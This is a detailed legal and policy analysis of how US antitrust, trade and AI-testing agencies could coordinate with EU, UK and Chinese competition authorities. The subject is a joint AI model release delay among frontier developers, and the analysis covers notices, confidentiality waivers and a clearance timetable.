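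To deal effectively with a foreign competition authority, a US agency should have a cooperation agreement with it covering notice, consultation and exchange of information in competition cases. The foreign authority should also recognize the agency as a counterpart. The agency needs the power to share confidential information, enough expertise to judge an AI safety agreement, and enough authority over the rest of the US government to keep it from challenging the safety agreement later. No agency meets all five conditions. The Antitrust Division and the FTC come closest, mainly because foreign competition authorities already work with them.

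### The 1991 agreement with the EU

The most important instrument is the cooperation agreement that the US government and the European Commission signed on September 23, 1991. The text published by the Department of Justice names the Antitrust Division and the FTC as the US competition authorities, so no other department can use it. France argued that the Commission had no power to conclude the agreement alone, and the Court of Justice agreed in 1994. The Council then had to approve it together with the Commission, which they did in the *Decision of the Council and the Commission of 10 April 1995* (1995).

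Each side has to notify the other when its enforcement may affect the other's important interests. Notification is ordinarily appropriate if an authority believes that the other government "required, encouraged or approved" the conduct. A release delay with a US certificate would clearly count as approved. A delay covered only by a notice under the July 2026 bill is harder to classify, because DOJ would not have to approve anything. But the Commission would find it hard to deny that Congress had encouraged the delay. The Commission would have to notify the US early enough to consider American views before sending the developers its formal objections. The US could then ask for prompt consultations, if necessary between the heads of the authorities.

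Each side also promises to "seek" to take account of the other's important interests when it decides whether to investigate and what penalty to impose. Article VI puts this form of comity in writing and lists six factors to consider. For a worldwide release delay, some factors favor the developers, who would sign the agreement in the United States and would not aim to harm Europeans in particular. Others do not, because the developers would also withhold models in Europe, and European customers would wait as long as American ones. Given *Wood Pulp*, the developers could not reasonably have expected a US exemption to protect them in Europe. A Commission decision would interfere with American enforcement only if a US agency had set its own conditions for the delay.

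The remaining factor, conflict with the other side's laws or stated economic policies, is the most promising. In *Wood Pulp*, the court looked only for a direct contradiction between the two legal systems. Under the 1991 agreement, American policy also counts, and it is normally shown by laws, decisions and official statements.

An exemption from Congress would be good evidence of that policy, but recent statements by US antitrust officials would not. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson (2025), in *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, urged foreign officials not to assume the worst about AI and regulate on that basis. That same month Gail Slater, then head of the Antitrust Division, compared regulation to a sledgehammer and antitrust to a scalpel in *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, and argued that competition between AI developers protects consumers.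 A European official could quote both of them to argue against a joint delay.

The best precedent for invoking American interests is Boeing's 1997 purchase of McDonnell Douglas. The FTC cleared the merger on July 1, while the European Commission was preparing to prohibit it. On July 13, the Defense Department and DOJ told the Commission that a prohibition could harm important US defense interests. The Commission cleared the merger on July 30 after Boeing made commercial concessions, and recorded that it had limited its action to civil aircraft. A national security warning can therefore narrow a case, but Boeing still had to address the Commission's competition concerns. In 2001, by contrast, the Commission prohibited General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, which DOJ had accepted with conditions.

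### Why the EU agreements cannot produce a clearance

The 1991 agreement covers the enforcement of competition law. It defines "enforcement activities" as investigations and proceedings, and the authorities promise to help each other with them as far as their laws, interests and resources allow. The agreement has no procedure for approving conduct. It does not require either side to change its law or drop a case, and either can leave on 60 days' notice.

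The second instrument, the Department of Justice's *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America and the European Communities* of June 1998, covers "positive comity", in which one authority asks another to act against conduct in the other's territory. DOJ had made such a request in 1997, asking the Commission to investigate European airlines that allegedly favored their own computer reservation system over that of SABRE, an American company. The Commission closed the case in 2000, after Air France agreed to treat SABRE equally.

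The exemption would remove the European Commission's formal basis for leaving a release delay by AI developers to US enforcers. Under the 1998 EU-US agreement, an authority that asks the other side to act against anticompetitive conduct will normally suspend its own investigation if certain conditions are met. But the agreement covers only conduct that is unlawful where it takes place, and the exemption would make the delay lawful in the United States.

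The other conditions would also be hard to meet. The Commission would normally defer only if the delay had no direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable impact on European consumers, or was mainly an American matter. It would also expect the US agency to investigate properly and try to obtain a remedy or start proceedings within six months, whereas the developers want the agency to defend their agreement.

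### Who may share confidential information?

The Division and the FTC generally need a company's consent to give a foreign authority documents obtained by legal compulsion. Congress created an exception in the International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act of 1994. If the US has a mutual assistance agreement with another country under the act, the US agencies can give that country evidence from their files and use their own powers to gather more. The other country has to offer similar help and protect the information as strongly as US law does. The act does not allow the agencies to share merger filings or classified information, and it restricts the use of grand jury evidence.

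The United States has made one such agreement under the act in more than 30 years, with Australia in April 1999, according to the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Cooperation Agreements* page. In 2007 the Antitrust Modernization Commission, a panel created by Congress, recommended clarifying a provision that seemed to require each agreement to let the recipient use evidence for non-antitrust purposes.

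AI developers might not welcome more agreements of this kind, because the act lets US agencies help a foreign investigation even if the conduct does not violate US antitrust law. Australia's competition authority could therefore ask DOJ for evidence about a release delay that Congress had exempted. DOJ could refuse if it thought helping was not in the public interest.

The EU agreements no longer cover the UK, where the main instrument is a framework that DOJ's Antitrust Division and the FTC signed in September 2020 with the competition agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The framework was supposed to provide the basis for bilateral agreements on sharing confidential information and gathering evidence across borders, according to the Department of Justice's *Assistant Attorney General Makan Delrahim Signs Antitrust Cooperation Framework*. Six years later, DOJ lists no bilateral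 agreement with the UK.

The Division can still call the CMA about an AI agreement, discuss the public facts and compare legal theories. It would normally need the developers' consent to exchange their confidential documents. Prosecutors can also obtain evidence through legal assistance treaties, but those cover criminal cases and would matter mainly if British prosecutors brought charges under the cartel offense.

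### China: a memorandum without a clear partner

On July 27, 2011, the Department of Justice's Antitrust Division and the FTC signed a memorandum with China's three antitrust agencies to promote communication and cooperation, the Department announced that day. At the time, the Ministry of Commerce reviewed mergers, the National Development and Reform Commission handled conduct related to prices, and the State Administration for Industry and Commerce handled the rest, according to Mondaq's *US, China Sign Antitrust Memorandum of Understanding*. The memorandum provided for a joint dialogue between senior officials and for direct cooperation between individual agencies. It did not change existing law in either country, according to Rusch's *U.S., Chinese Authorities Sign Antitrust Memorandum of Understanding*.

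In 2018, China transferred all three agencies' antitrust work to SAMR, so none of the Chinese signatories now enforces the Anti-Monopoly Law. The Department of Justice (DOJ) still lists the memorandum under two of the old agencies and lists no newer document with SAMR. SAMR may regard itself as the successor, but a developer cannot be sure that any Chinese agency would answer a request made under the memorandum. The only guidance DOJ lists for cooperation with China on individual cases dates from November 2011 and covers mergers.

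The EU updated its arrangements with China in 2019, when it agreed terms for a competition policy dialogue and practical guidance for working with SAMR on antitrust investigations (European Commission, *Bilateral relations*). European officials therefore have a clearer route to SAMR than American officials do in a case about an agreement between competitors.

Among US officials, trade negotiators have made the most progress on Chinese competition cases. China's promise in late 2025 to end its investigations of US chip companies came out of talks between presidents, not contacts between antitrust agencies. If SAMR opened a case over the access-denial agreement, the White House would probably have to negotiate over it alongside tariffs and export controls. The outcome for the developers would then depend on how much the administration was willing to concede on their behalf.

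### Commerce: export certificates and AI testing

Two parts of the Commerce Department have relevant functions. The International Trade Administration issues export trade certificates with DOJ's concurrence, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests AI models.

An applicant for an export certificate must show that its conduct will not substantially reduce competition or restrain trade within the United States, or substantially restrain a competitor's exports. The conduct also must not unreasonably affect American prices, amount to unfair competition against other exporters, or be likely to return the exported goods or services to the American market.

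A worldwide release delay would fail the first requirement because Americans would wait for the models too. A delay that applied only to foreign customers would fit better, but it would be the hardest version to defend to the European Commission. The access-denial agreement might also fit if it covered only accounts abroad, since certified export conduct can include a refusal to export. But Commerce publishes notices of its certificates, so SAMR would have an official American document approving a boycott of Chinese companies.

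CAISI has the technical knowledge that competition authorities lack. In April 2024 its predecessor agreed to work with the UK's AI safety institute, and later that year the two jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In November 2024 the predecessor helped found an international network of AI institutes, whose members include the EU, the UK, Japan, Canada and Singapore, but not China.

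The other institutes are not competition authorities and cannot promise that an agreement is lawful, but their findings could still strongly influence the authorities. If CAISI and the British institute both found that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, the CMA would have trouble dismissing the danger as an excuse for collusion. The EU's representative in the network, its AI Office, is part of the European Commission, so the Commission's competition officials could also receive a shared technical finding from colleagues they trust.

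### How the Transportation Department gained a counterpart

The Department of Transportation (DOT) is an example of how an agency that doesn't enforce antitrust law can gain a formal role abroad. When Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board at the end of 1984, DOT took over its power to approve international airline agreements and grant them immunity from US antitrust law. European authorities applied their own law to the alliances formed under these agreements, so they could prohibit an alliance that DOT had immunized.

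The EU and US dealt with this problem in their 2007 aviation agreement. Under its second annex, DOT and the European Commission cooperate on competition in air transport. They are to meet regularly, reduce conflicts between their decisions and promote compatible approaches to airline alliances. The two systems remain separate, and neither authority can approve an alliance for the other. In 2010 they published a joint study of transatlantic alliances and reached compatible decisions on the alliance involving American Airlines and British Airways.

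The Commission had a reason to talk to DOT because DOT had a statutory decision to make, and the annex to the aviation agreement then named DOT as a counterpart. A US agency that issued certificates for AI agreements would have a similar claim to be a counterpart, whereas one that only received notices would have much less to discuss. The aviation agreement was also part of a larger bargain over flying rights, which both sides wanted. To get a comparable annex for AI, the US might have to offer something in return, such as access to its test results. Formal cooperation began in 2008, 23 years after DOT first received its immunity powers, although an agreement limited to AI safety could go faster.

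DOT's experience also shows a risk of having two American agencies judge the same agreement. In June 2009, DOJ publicly objected to much of the immunity that Continental Airlines and its Star Alliance partners wanted. DOT granted most of it the following month, with some extra limits. A foreign authority that doubted the alliance could have cited DOJ's objections.

### What security agencies could add

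American security agencies know more than competition officials about theft, cyberattacks and weapons. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already works with foreign partners on AI. In November 2023, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines on building secure AI systems, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. CISA would be a natural partner for the information-sharing agreement, though mainly on technical matters.

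US security agencies deal with foreign security agencies, which do not enforce competition law. Much of the US agencies' best evidence is also classified, and the European Commission could not easily base a public decision on documents that a complainant or a court might not be able to see. US security agencies would be most useful in supporting an antitrust agency, as the Defense Department did in the Boeing case.

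### How the agencies compare

| Agency | Competition agreement in force | Foreign counterpart | Sharing confidential information | Expertise | Power to bind other US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust Division | EU, UK framework; uncertain with China | European Commission, CMA; SAMR unclear | Usually with consent; wider powers with Australia | Strong on competition, limited on AI danger | Limited. DOJ also conducts most federal litigation |
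| FTC | Same | Same | Same | Strong on competition, limited on AI danger | Very limited |
| Commerce | None | AI institutes, not competition authorities | Depends on companies' consent | Strong on AI testing; relies on DOJ for competition | Certificates protect export conduct only |
| Transportation | Aviation annex with the EU | European Commission, for airlines | Within legal limits | Airlines only | Can grant airlines immunity |
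| Security agencies | None | Foreign security agencies | Classified evidence is hard to use | Strong on threats, none on competition | None under antitrust law |

None of these agencies could make a binding promise to a foreign government on its own, because federal law requires an agency to consult the State Department before it concludes an international agreement. An informal assurance would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so a foreign authority might reasonably ask how long the US position would hold.

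### Who would receive the notices

Under the June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives, notices of a planned delay would go to both the Attorney General and the FTC. Under the July bill in the U.S. Senate, they would go only to the Antitrust Division. Neither mentions foreign authorities, and both limit what officials may do with a notice.

The July bill allows a notice, and any information that would reveal its substance, to be used only for the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction. This seems to prevent the Antitrust Division from passing the notice to the FTC, which has no such power under the bill. The June amendment has a similar restriction, but it lets either agency seek an injunction, so both could use the notice for that purpose.

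If the European Commission told Washington that it was investigating a release delay, the Division could not send the Commission the notice or describe its contents. The 1991 agreement would not override this restriction, because it lets each side withhold information that its own law protects. If the Commission contacted the FTC instead, the staff it reached might never have seen the notice.

The bill makes no exception for sharing with the companies' consent. The developers could still send the Commission their own copy of the notice, because the restriction applies only to officials. But the Division could not confirm that the copy was complete or comment on its contents. Congress could fix most of this by letting the Division use a notice to consult the FTC and, if the companies consent, foreign authorities.

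### Who is in charge

The Antitrust Division has lacked stable leadership. Slater had left by February 2026, when Acting Assistant Attorney General Omeed Assefi joined the FTC in asking for comments on new guidelines for competitor collaborations (DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026)). Assefi later left too. In late June, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, DOJ's third-ranking official, took over direct oversight without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*.

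President Trump nominated Adam Candeub, general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission, to lead the Division on July 21 (Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Nominates FCC Lawyer Adam Candeub to Head Antitrust Division at Justice* (2026)). Several Democrats challenged his independence at an August hearing (Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence*). There is no sign that the Senate had confirmed him by early December. Even a confirmed head might not be free to carry out an agenda, according to FGS Global's *Candeub confirmation hearing sharpens the enforcement agenda, leaves the independence question open*.

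The vacancy could cause a practical problem, because the July bill requires notice to the Assistant Attorney General in charge of the Division. If nobody holds that post, developers should address the notice to the official performing its duties and keep proof of delivery. Otherwise, a plaintiff might argue that they never gave valid notice.

A foreign authority may also wonder whether the Division's view of an agreement is a legal judgment or a political one. In September, Woodward said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for DOJ's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials (Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*). Somebody accountable does have to set enforcement policy, but a reasoned assessment by career lawyers and economists would probably carry more weight in Brussels than a letter from an appointee. The Division may also have fewer career staff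 available to write one, because in October Woodward encouraged its lawyers to take temporary posts in a new fraud division, according to CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail* (2026).

The FTC has more stable leadership than DOJ under Ferguson but is no longer clearly more independent. A Supreme Court decision left it as answerable to the White House as DOJ, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. Lawyers at Wiley expect the FTC's enforcement to change more with each administration (Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*). An assurance from either agency could therefore lose its value after a presidential election. This risk matters more for a standing plan to delay dangerous models than for a single 90-day delay.

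### International bodies and transatlantic disputes

In January 2026, President Trump decided to withdraw the United States from 66 international organizations and agreements. The advocacy group Foreign Policy for America argued in its *Statement on U.S. Withdrawal from International Organizations* (2026) that this would weaken American influence. The withdrawals do not appear to affect the two main forums for competition officials, the Competition Committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the International Competition Network, an informal network of agencies.

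The International Competition Network held its 25th annual conference in Manila in May 2026. Its *Statement of Achievements 2025/2026* (2026) describes the network's core principle as promoting convergence and effective cooperation. US officials could use such a meeting to explain an exemption and learn how other agencies would assess a joint delay. However, the network cannot approve an agreement, and China's competition authority has traditionally stayed outside it.

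Disputes over technology regulation are a bigger obstacle. In February 2025, Trump signed a memorandum directing his administration to respond to what he called overseas extortion of American companies. Ferguson told the Seoul conference that September that mistreatment of US companies would affect the FTC's ability to cooperate on antitrust. Two days later, the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump threatened a trade investigation. In December, the State Department barred former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four other Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of promoting censorship.

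The EU and US could still cooperate on AI safety, and von der Leyen's promise of talks with developers suggests some interest. But a US request for leniency might look like another attempt to shield American technology companies from EU law. The Commission would also have to explain to European developers why four American rivals deserved special treatment. Ferguson asked foreign governments for equal treatment, which would not help developers who need an exception.

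Foreign developers could also use the July bill's exemption, so the US could present the exemption as a safety measure open to everyone. That argument works for the release-delay agreement if foreign developers can join. It is much weaker for access denial, whose purpose is to keep Chinese companies out.

### One lead agency or joint responsibility?

A single lead agency could act faster and give foreign authorities one contact and one consistent answer. Developers would also not have to persuade two agencies while a dangerous model was awaiting release. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division is the natural choice because it prosecutes criminal cartels, helps decide on export certificates and can consult national security lawyers in the same department.

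The case for joint responsibility is that the FTC cannot be left out in practice. The 1991 and 1998 agreements give it the same status as the Division. It has also studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, and published a staff report in January 2025. Because it enforces its own statute, it could still dispute the developers' good faith after the Division had decided not to act.

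The FTC's recent record suggests that its support would be hard to win. Four manufacturers with about 99% of the American heavy-truck market had agreed with California's air regulator to follow its emissions rules, and to keep limiting output even if a court struck those rules down. In August 2025 the FTC got the manufacturers to state in writing that the agreement was unenforceable and to commit not to make a similar one with a state regulator. Commissioner Mark Meador's *America First Antitrust* (2026) described the arrangement as regulatory authority "laundered through a private agreement". An AI exemption passed by Congress would have much more democratic legitimacy than the truck agreement, but a release delay would still involve four dominant companies agreeing to limit output with official support.

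If both agencies had to approve an agreement, either could block it, and under the June amendment either could end the protection later. That is too much uncertainty for companies that also need to convince the European Commission. But leaving the FTC uninformed, as the July bill seems to do, risks the kind of public disagreement that DOJ and DOT had over the Star Alliance.

The Antitrust Division should probably be the lead agency, with the FTC receiving a copy of every application and a short deadline to object. CAISI would assess the danger and how long the developers need to reduce it, while the Division would decide on competition and deal with the foreign authorities. Commerce and DOJ already divide the work on export certificates in a similar way. For the Division's decision to count abroad as the American position, the statute would have to bar the FTC from challenging conduct that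 a certificate covers. Until Congress creates such a procedure, developers should brief both agencies, because the European Commission can contact either one.

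## Coordinating clearance in several countries

A foreign review can easily outlast a 90-day delay. China's review of the P3 shipping alliance, for example, took nine months. The developers should therefore draft a standing plan, take it to the authorities early, and start a delay only if a model later crosses the agreed capability level.

### A timetable for the release-delay agreement

Suppose that Congress passes the July 2026 bill in early 2027 and the four developers start work that March. A realistic schedule might look like this:

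| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | Send DOJ a first notice, then draft the scope of the plan |
| April | Decide where to file and sign confidentiality waivers |
| May | Approach DOJ, the European Commission and the CMA in the same week |
| June 1 | File the formal requests |
| Early January 2028 | Receive the Commission's guidance letter |
| Late January | Align the conditions and sign the plan |
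| March 1 | A model crosses the threshold. Send DOJ a second notice and start the delay |
| March 30 and April 29 | Independent monitor reports to the authorities |
| May 29 | Day 90. The delay ends automatically |
| June 30 | Publish a final report |

Waiting for the Commission's letter takes up most of this time. The Commission received the requests for its first two guidance letters in December 2024 and answered both on July 9, 2025, about seven months later, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Guidance in Uncharted Territory*. The law firm A&L Goodbody, in *A turning point for sustainability cooperation under competition law*, called this reasonably prompt and suggested that AI companies might use the same route.

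But developers should allow for more than seven months. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022) sets no deadline and commits the Commission only to "best efforts" to tell applicants within a reasonable time what it intends to do. A joint delay of AI models also raises harder questions than a joint purchase of port equipment. If the Commission took a year, the plan would not be ready until the summer of 2028.

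### Scope and the first notice

The draft should name the covered risk, the capability test, the companies, the countries and the events that end a delay. A delay of "up to 90 days, ending for each model when it passes the test" would be much easier to defend before the European Commission than a fixed 90 days.

The Commission considers a request only once planning is well advanced, so it might reject a plan as hypothetical if it depends on a future model. The developers can reduce this risk by submitting a complete text, choosing a monitor, and running the capability test on their existing models to show that the test works.

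A standing plan also makes it hard to comply with the U.S. Senate bill, which requires developers to notify DOJ before they undertake a delay and to give details of the "specific" risk. In March 2027 nobody would know which model will cause concern or why. If the developers waited until they knew, a plaintiff could argue that competitors had negotiated for a year without giving notice. They should therefore notify DOJ of the kinds of risk the plan covers before they first discuss it, and send another notice with details of the particular model before each delay. Until a delay starts, each developer should keep its own launch schedule and not share it with the others.

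### Where to file

The developers should file in the EU and the UK, where the release delay would almost certainly fall under competition law. In the UK, they would ask ministers for an exclusion order and the CMA for its views. If they sell in Australia, it is worth filing there too, because its authority can approve an agreement in advance. They should not file voluntarily in China, because SAMR has no procedure for approving the plan, and a submission would give it a written account of an agreement it might otherwise ignore.

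Filing in the EU has its own risks. The developers can withdraw a request, but the Commission keeps the information and can use it to start a case. They can limit this risk by first holding the informal, confidential talks that the Commission offers. If officials react badly, the developers can still change the plan or drop it before filing. The Commission also normally refuses to consider an agreement that is already before a national court or competition authority, so a subscriber who sued in Amsterdam in May could block a request filed in June.

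Filing with a national authority first can help too. Steptoe notes that in June 2024, before the Commission considered the carmakers' plan to negotiate patent licenses together, Germany's competition authority had approved it. A favorable national decision gives Commission officials a reasoned analysis to start from. However, the Commission's letter came 13 months after the German approval, so AI developers would do better to approach the authorities at the same time.

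The developers also need to protect dangerous technical details. The European Commission may share a request with the national competition authorities of all member states, and a full account of how a model helps someone make a pathogen should not circulate that widely. The developers could give that account to the EU's AI Office and the British AI Security Institute, and give competition officials only those bodies' conclusions.

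### How confidentiality waivers work

By signing a confidentiality waiver, a company lets authorities share information it gave them in confidence. Companies use waivers mainly in merger reviews. When a merger needs approval in Washington, Brussels and London, officials in each city hold the companies' internal documents but generally cannot discuss them with the others. Waivers allow them to compare theories of harm, coordinate timing and agree on remedies. Without this coordination, one authority might require the companies to sell a factory that another had relied on them to keep.

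The US agencies released a joint model waiver in September 2013 for both merger and non-merger cases. A company that signs the Federal Trade Commission's *Model Waiver of Confidentiality* gives up the protection of several statutes, including the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which governs merger filings. Only the authorities named in a waiver may share the information. The Department of Justice's *Model Waiver of Confidentiality* (2015) covers information that a US agency obtained from the company in a particular investigation, and leaves the foreign authority to protect it under its own laws. Waivers are voluntary, and refusing one does not prejudice the outcome, according to Mondaq's *US antitrust agencies issue revised model waiver of confidentiality*.

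AI developers would need to change the model in several places:

- It should refer to the plan instead of an investigation, because DOJ may never open one.
- It should name the new AI statute, so that nobody has to decide whether a general reference to other laws covers it.
- Each developer should sign for its own information only and let the authorities, not its rivals, see it.
- It should exclude legal advice. The Court of Justice held in 2010 that companies cannot claim legal privilege for communications with in-house lawyers in Commission investigations, although US law often protects them.

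The developers would also have to sign waivers for the Commission and the CMA, which have their own confidentiality rules. The EU and the UK have signed a cooperation agreement on competition, their first since Brexit, which makes it more natural to approach the two authorities together. Meeting jointly with DOJ, the Commission and the CMA in May would let the developers hear conflicting demands before they file.

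### Foreign submissions in American lawsuits

The subscribers suing the developers in California, or later plaintiffs, could obtain anything the developers write to a foreign authority. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including copies of submissions to foreign governments. American courts have disagreed about whether respect for the foreign authority should prevent this. In the *Vitamins* litigation, a federal court in Washington ordered companies in 2002 to produce submissions they had made to foreign authorities. A California court refused a similar request in *Rubber Chemicals* in 2007, after the Commission objected that disclosure would discourage companies from cooperating with it. In 2010, a New York court refused to order that confidential Commission documents be produced in a case about card fees.

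The courts that refused did so partly to protect the Commission's ability to investigate secret cartels. Developers who voluntarily asked for guidance on an open agreement would have a weaker claim to the same protection.

What the developers submit in one country could also be used against them in another. To qualify under Article 101(3), they would argue that customers get a better product after the delay. Under the US bill, they would have to prove that their exclusive purpose was to reduce a covered risk. A plaintiff could quote the European filing as evidence that they also wanted to improve their products. Internal plans might show that a company feared losing customers if it waited alone. Those plans would support the case in Brussels for a joint agreement, but an American jury might see them as evidence of a commercial motive.

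One team of lawyers should therefore write all the submissions. They can describe better products as an effect of the safety work, not as a reason for the delay, and can argue that the agreement is lawful even if it restricts competition, without conceding that it does. The developers can discuss difficult points orally in the early talks, but their formal EU request has to contain full information, and they should assume that a plaintiff will read it. The Commission publishes its guidance letters with business secrets removed. It released the public version of the port letter on September 3, 2025, eight weeks after sending it (MLex, *Port operators see EU publish text of guidance on joint purchasing plan*, 2025).

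### Can DOJ show a notice to a foreign authority?

Section 3(e) of the U.S. Senate bill allows DOJ to use a notice "solely" for its injunction power in section 4. It also exempts the notice from the Freedom of Information Act and requires DOJ to withhold it from the public "without discretion". The bill does not mention consent, so it is unclear whether the developers could sign a waiver letting DOJ show their notice to the European Commission.

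The best argument that companies could waive the protection in section 3(e) comes from merger practice. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act keeps merger filings confidential and has no consent exception either, yet the US agencies routinely accept waivers. In 1985, two appeals courts held that the act did not let the FTC give merger filings to state attorneys general. States now often get the filings by asking the companies for waivers. If section 3(e) likewise exists to protect the companies, they should be able to waive it.

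DOJ could also argue that talking to a foreign authority helps it apply section 4, which allows an injunction if DOJ shows that a delay would probably increase covered risks overall. Whether a delay would do so depends partly on whether foreign developers would catch up. But this argument works only if DOJ is genuinely considering an injunction, whereas the developers want DOJ to support their agreement.

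The opposing argument rests on the word "solely" in section 3(e), which restricts what officials may do with a notice as well as its disclosure. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act restricts only disclosure. A company can waive its own confidentiality, but it cannot normally give officials a power that Congress withheld. Section 3(e) also has no consent exception, although Congress wrote one into the Antitrust Civil Process Act, which lets DOJ demand documents in civil investigations.

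The restrictive reading seems more faithful to the text, and a cautious DOJ lawyer would probably follow it. Under that reading, DOJ might not even be able to confirm to a court in a private lawsuit that it had received the notice, so the developers should keep their own proof.

There are two ways around the problem. DOJ could freely discuss a published version of the plan, such as the notice in the *London Gazette* that protects executives from the UK cartel offense. The developers could also send the same facts to DOJ separately, in a request for a business review letter, and sign an ordinary waiver for that request, because section 3(e) covers only what they submit under the notice provision. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's respondents recommended such requests but emphasized the word "prompt", presumably because the answers are often slow.

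Congress could settle the question with a short addition to section 3(e):

The Assistant Attorney General may share a notice with the Federal Trade Commission. If every company that submitted the notice consents in writing, the Assistant Attorney General may also share it with the foreign authorities named in the consent, to consult them about the agreement it covers. Those authorities must first agree to keep the notice confidential. Refusing consent does not affect the exemption, and giving consent does not waive any legal privilege.

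The addition should leave the ban on other uses in place, because that ban also stops DOJ from using the notice as evidence in a criminal case. If Congress also required foreign authorities to promise not to use the notice against the companies, the Commission would probably refuse, since its own guidance procedure lets it use what applicants submit. It would be better to let the companies decide whether to accept the risk that a foreign authority uses the notice against them.

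The sponsors have already shown that they are willing to redraft. Their July 13 amendment to the defense bill had the same narrow wording on delays as the June amendment in the House, and they broadened that wording ten days later. The July 13 amendment appears in the same pages of the Congressional Record as *Senate Resolution 801* (2026).

### From matching conditions to the final report

DOJ might want a threshold linked closely to one covered risk, the Commission a shorter delay and open membership, and the CMA public reporting. The developers can usually satisfy all three by adopting the strictest version of each condition everywhere. For example, if the Commission accepts a delay of at most 45 days, they would apply that limit worldwide.

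The developers have to make these changes in the right order, because a Commission guidance letter no longer applies if the facts differ materially from those in the request. A change made for DOJ in January 2028 could therefore mean that they can't rely on a letter they have just received. They should keep the Commission informed of US and UK demands while it is still working on the letter, and send it the final text before they sign.

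On March 1, 2028, the developers would send the second notice, publish the *Gazette* notice and tell customers which models are affected. The monitor would then collect the test results and tell each developer only whether its own model may launch. On days 30 and 60, it should report what safeguards the developers have added and whether the remaining time is still needed. Without these reports, the developers would have little evidence that they were using the delay to make their models safer.

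The delay should end on day 90 without a vote, and earlier for any model that passes the test. Each developer would then choose its own launch date, because a joint launch would be a separate agreement with no safety purpose. A further delay would require new evidence, a new notice and probably new contact with the authorities. The developers should keep their records, since plaintiffs in US antitrust cases generally have four years to sue.

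### When the danger is urgent

A company that finds a serious danger before the plan is ready can hold back its own model immediately without anyone's permission, as long as it decides without discussing launch plans with its rivals. It can also warn rivals about the technical weakness and report it to governments. If each rival then tests its own model and decides alone, there may be no agreement to clear.

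If that is not enough, the developers can ask for emergency assurance. In March 2020, DOJ and the FTC promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The Commission sent its comfort letter to drug manufacturers within weeks, and British ministers excluded supermarkets from competition law about a week after announcing the plan. But none of these measures helped companies withhold a product.

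The developers could also start a short joint hold, say 14 days, on the day they notify the authorities. This would break EU law if they could not meet the conditions of Article 101(3), and most of any EU fine would not depend on how long the hold lasted. But customers would lose much less than in a 90-day delay, and the authorities could object before the developers extended the hold. If the developers had good evidence of a mass-casualty risk, most boards would probably accept the legal risk.

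### What Congress should put in a certificate

If Congress replaced notice with a certificate, the simplest safeguard for developers would be a warning on the certificate that it has no effect on foreign competition law. Large companies already know this, but a start-up invited to join an agreement might not. The warning would also make it harder for a company to claim that the US government had misled it.

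Foreign clearance should not be a condition of the certificate. China has no procedure for giving it, and the Commission can decline to answer. Requiring it would also give a veto over an American safety measure to foreign governments, including those whose own developers would benefit if American developers stayed exposed to antitrust liability. Applicants should instead have to list the foreign laws they have considered and report any foreign investigation within a few days.

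It makes more sense to require the US agency to consult. With the companies' consent, DOJ would send the application to the Commission and the CMA within ten days, but could decide without waiting for their replies. Without this duty, DOJ might do nothing, because the administration has dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging". Law360 reports that the companies had approached federal regulators as well as Congress. But a duty to consult cannot make DOJ a good advocate, and an unsympathetic official might just pass on doubts about the plan.

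Competition guidance is often limited to a particular territory. The Commission's port letter covers only the European Economic Area and lasts five years, according to CDE Almería's *Commission issues guidance on sustainability deal to cut CO₂ emissions*. A certificate limited to the United States would weaken a safety delay, because the same models would be available abroad. A better rule would let the developers suspend the delay in any country that prohibits it, and require DOJ to decide within days whether the delay is still worth keeping elsewhere.

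Congress should require independent monitoring when developers agree to delays, but not when they only share information, because monitoring would slow down urgent warnings. The monitor should report to the authorities and have no financial interest in the developers. Plaintiffs could use its reports as evidence, but honest developers would usually gain more from the reports than they lost, since they have to prove their good faith.

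Five years is too long for an AI certificate. One issued in December 2021 would have covered a plan written before ChatGPT was released and lasted until December 2026. Two years for the plan and 90 days for each delay, without automatic renewal, seem reasonable. Congress could also set an expiry date for the exemption itself, as it did for the oil-sharing exemption, and review how companies had used it.

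### Mandates, treaties and Australian authorization

Government orders to individual developers would avoid most of this work because the companies would not need an agreement. Such orders can also take effect quickly. Just Security reports that concerns about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models led the US government to impose export controls on them for 18 days in 2026. A recent executive order also called for a 30-day government review of new frontier models before release (earlier reports had mentioned 90 days), but this review is voluntary. If four developers jointly decided to give the government 90 days instead, that would again be an agreement, and they would have no compulsion defense.

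One Chamber respondent preferred regulation in advance to an exemption or guidance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lack the incentive to protect the public. That argument is strong for dangers that officials can define beforehand, but weaker for one that a company's researchers discover a week before launch, unless the law gives an agency emergency powers.

Under an intergovernmental agreement, several countries would set the same threshold and length for a delay, and each would order its own developers to comply. If China joined, this would also answer the objection that a delay lets less cautious developers catch up. The agreement could not override Article 101, because the EU's founding treaties take precedence over its international agreements, but it would not need to if developers were only obeying their own governments' orders. The problem is that such an agreement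 would take time to reach. Oil-importing countries created a sharing system in 1974 only after an embargo, and governments have not had a comparable shock from AI.

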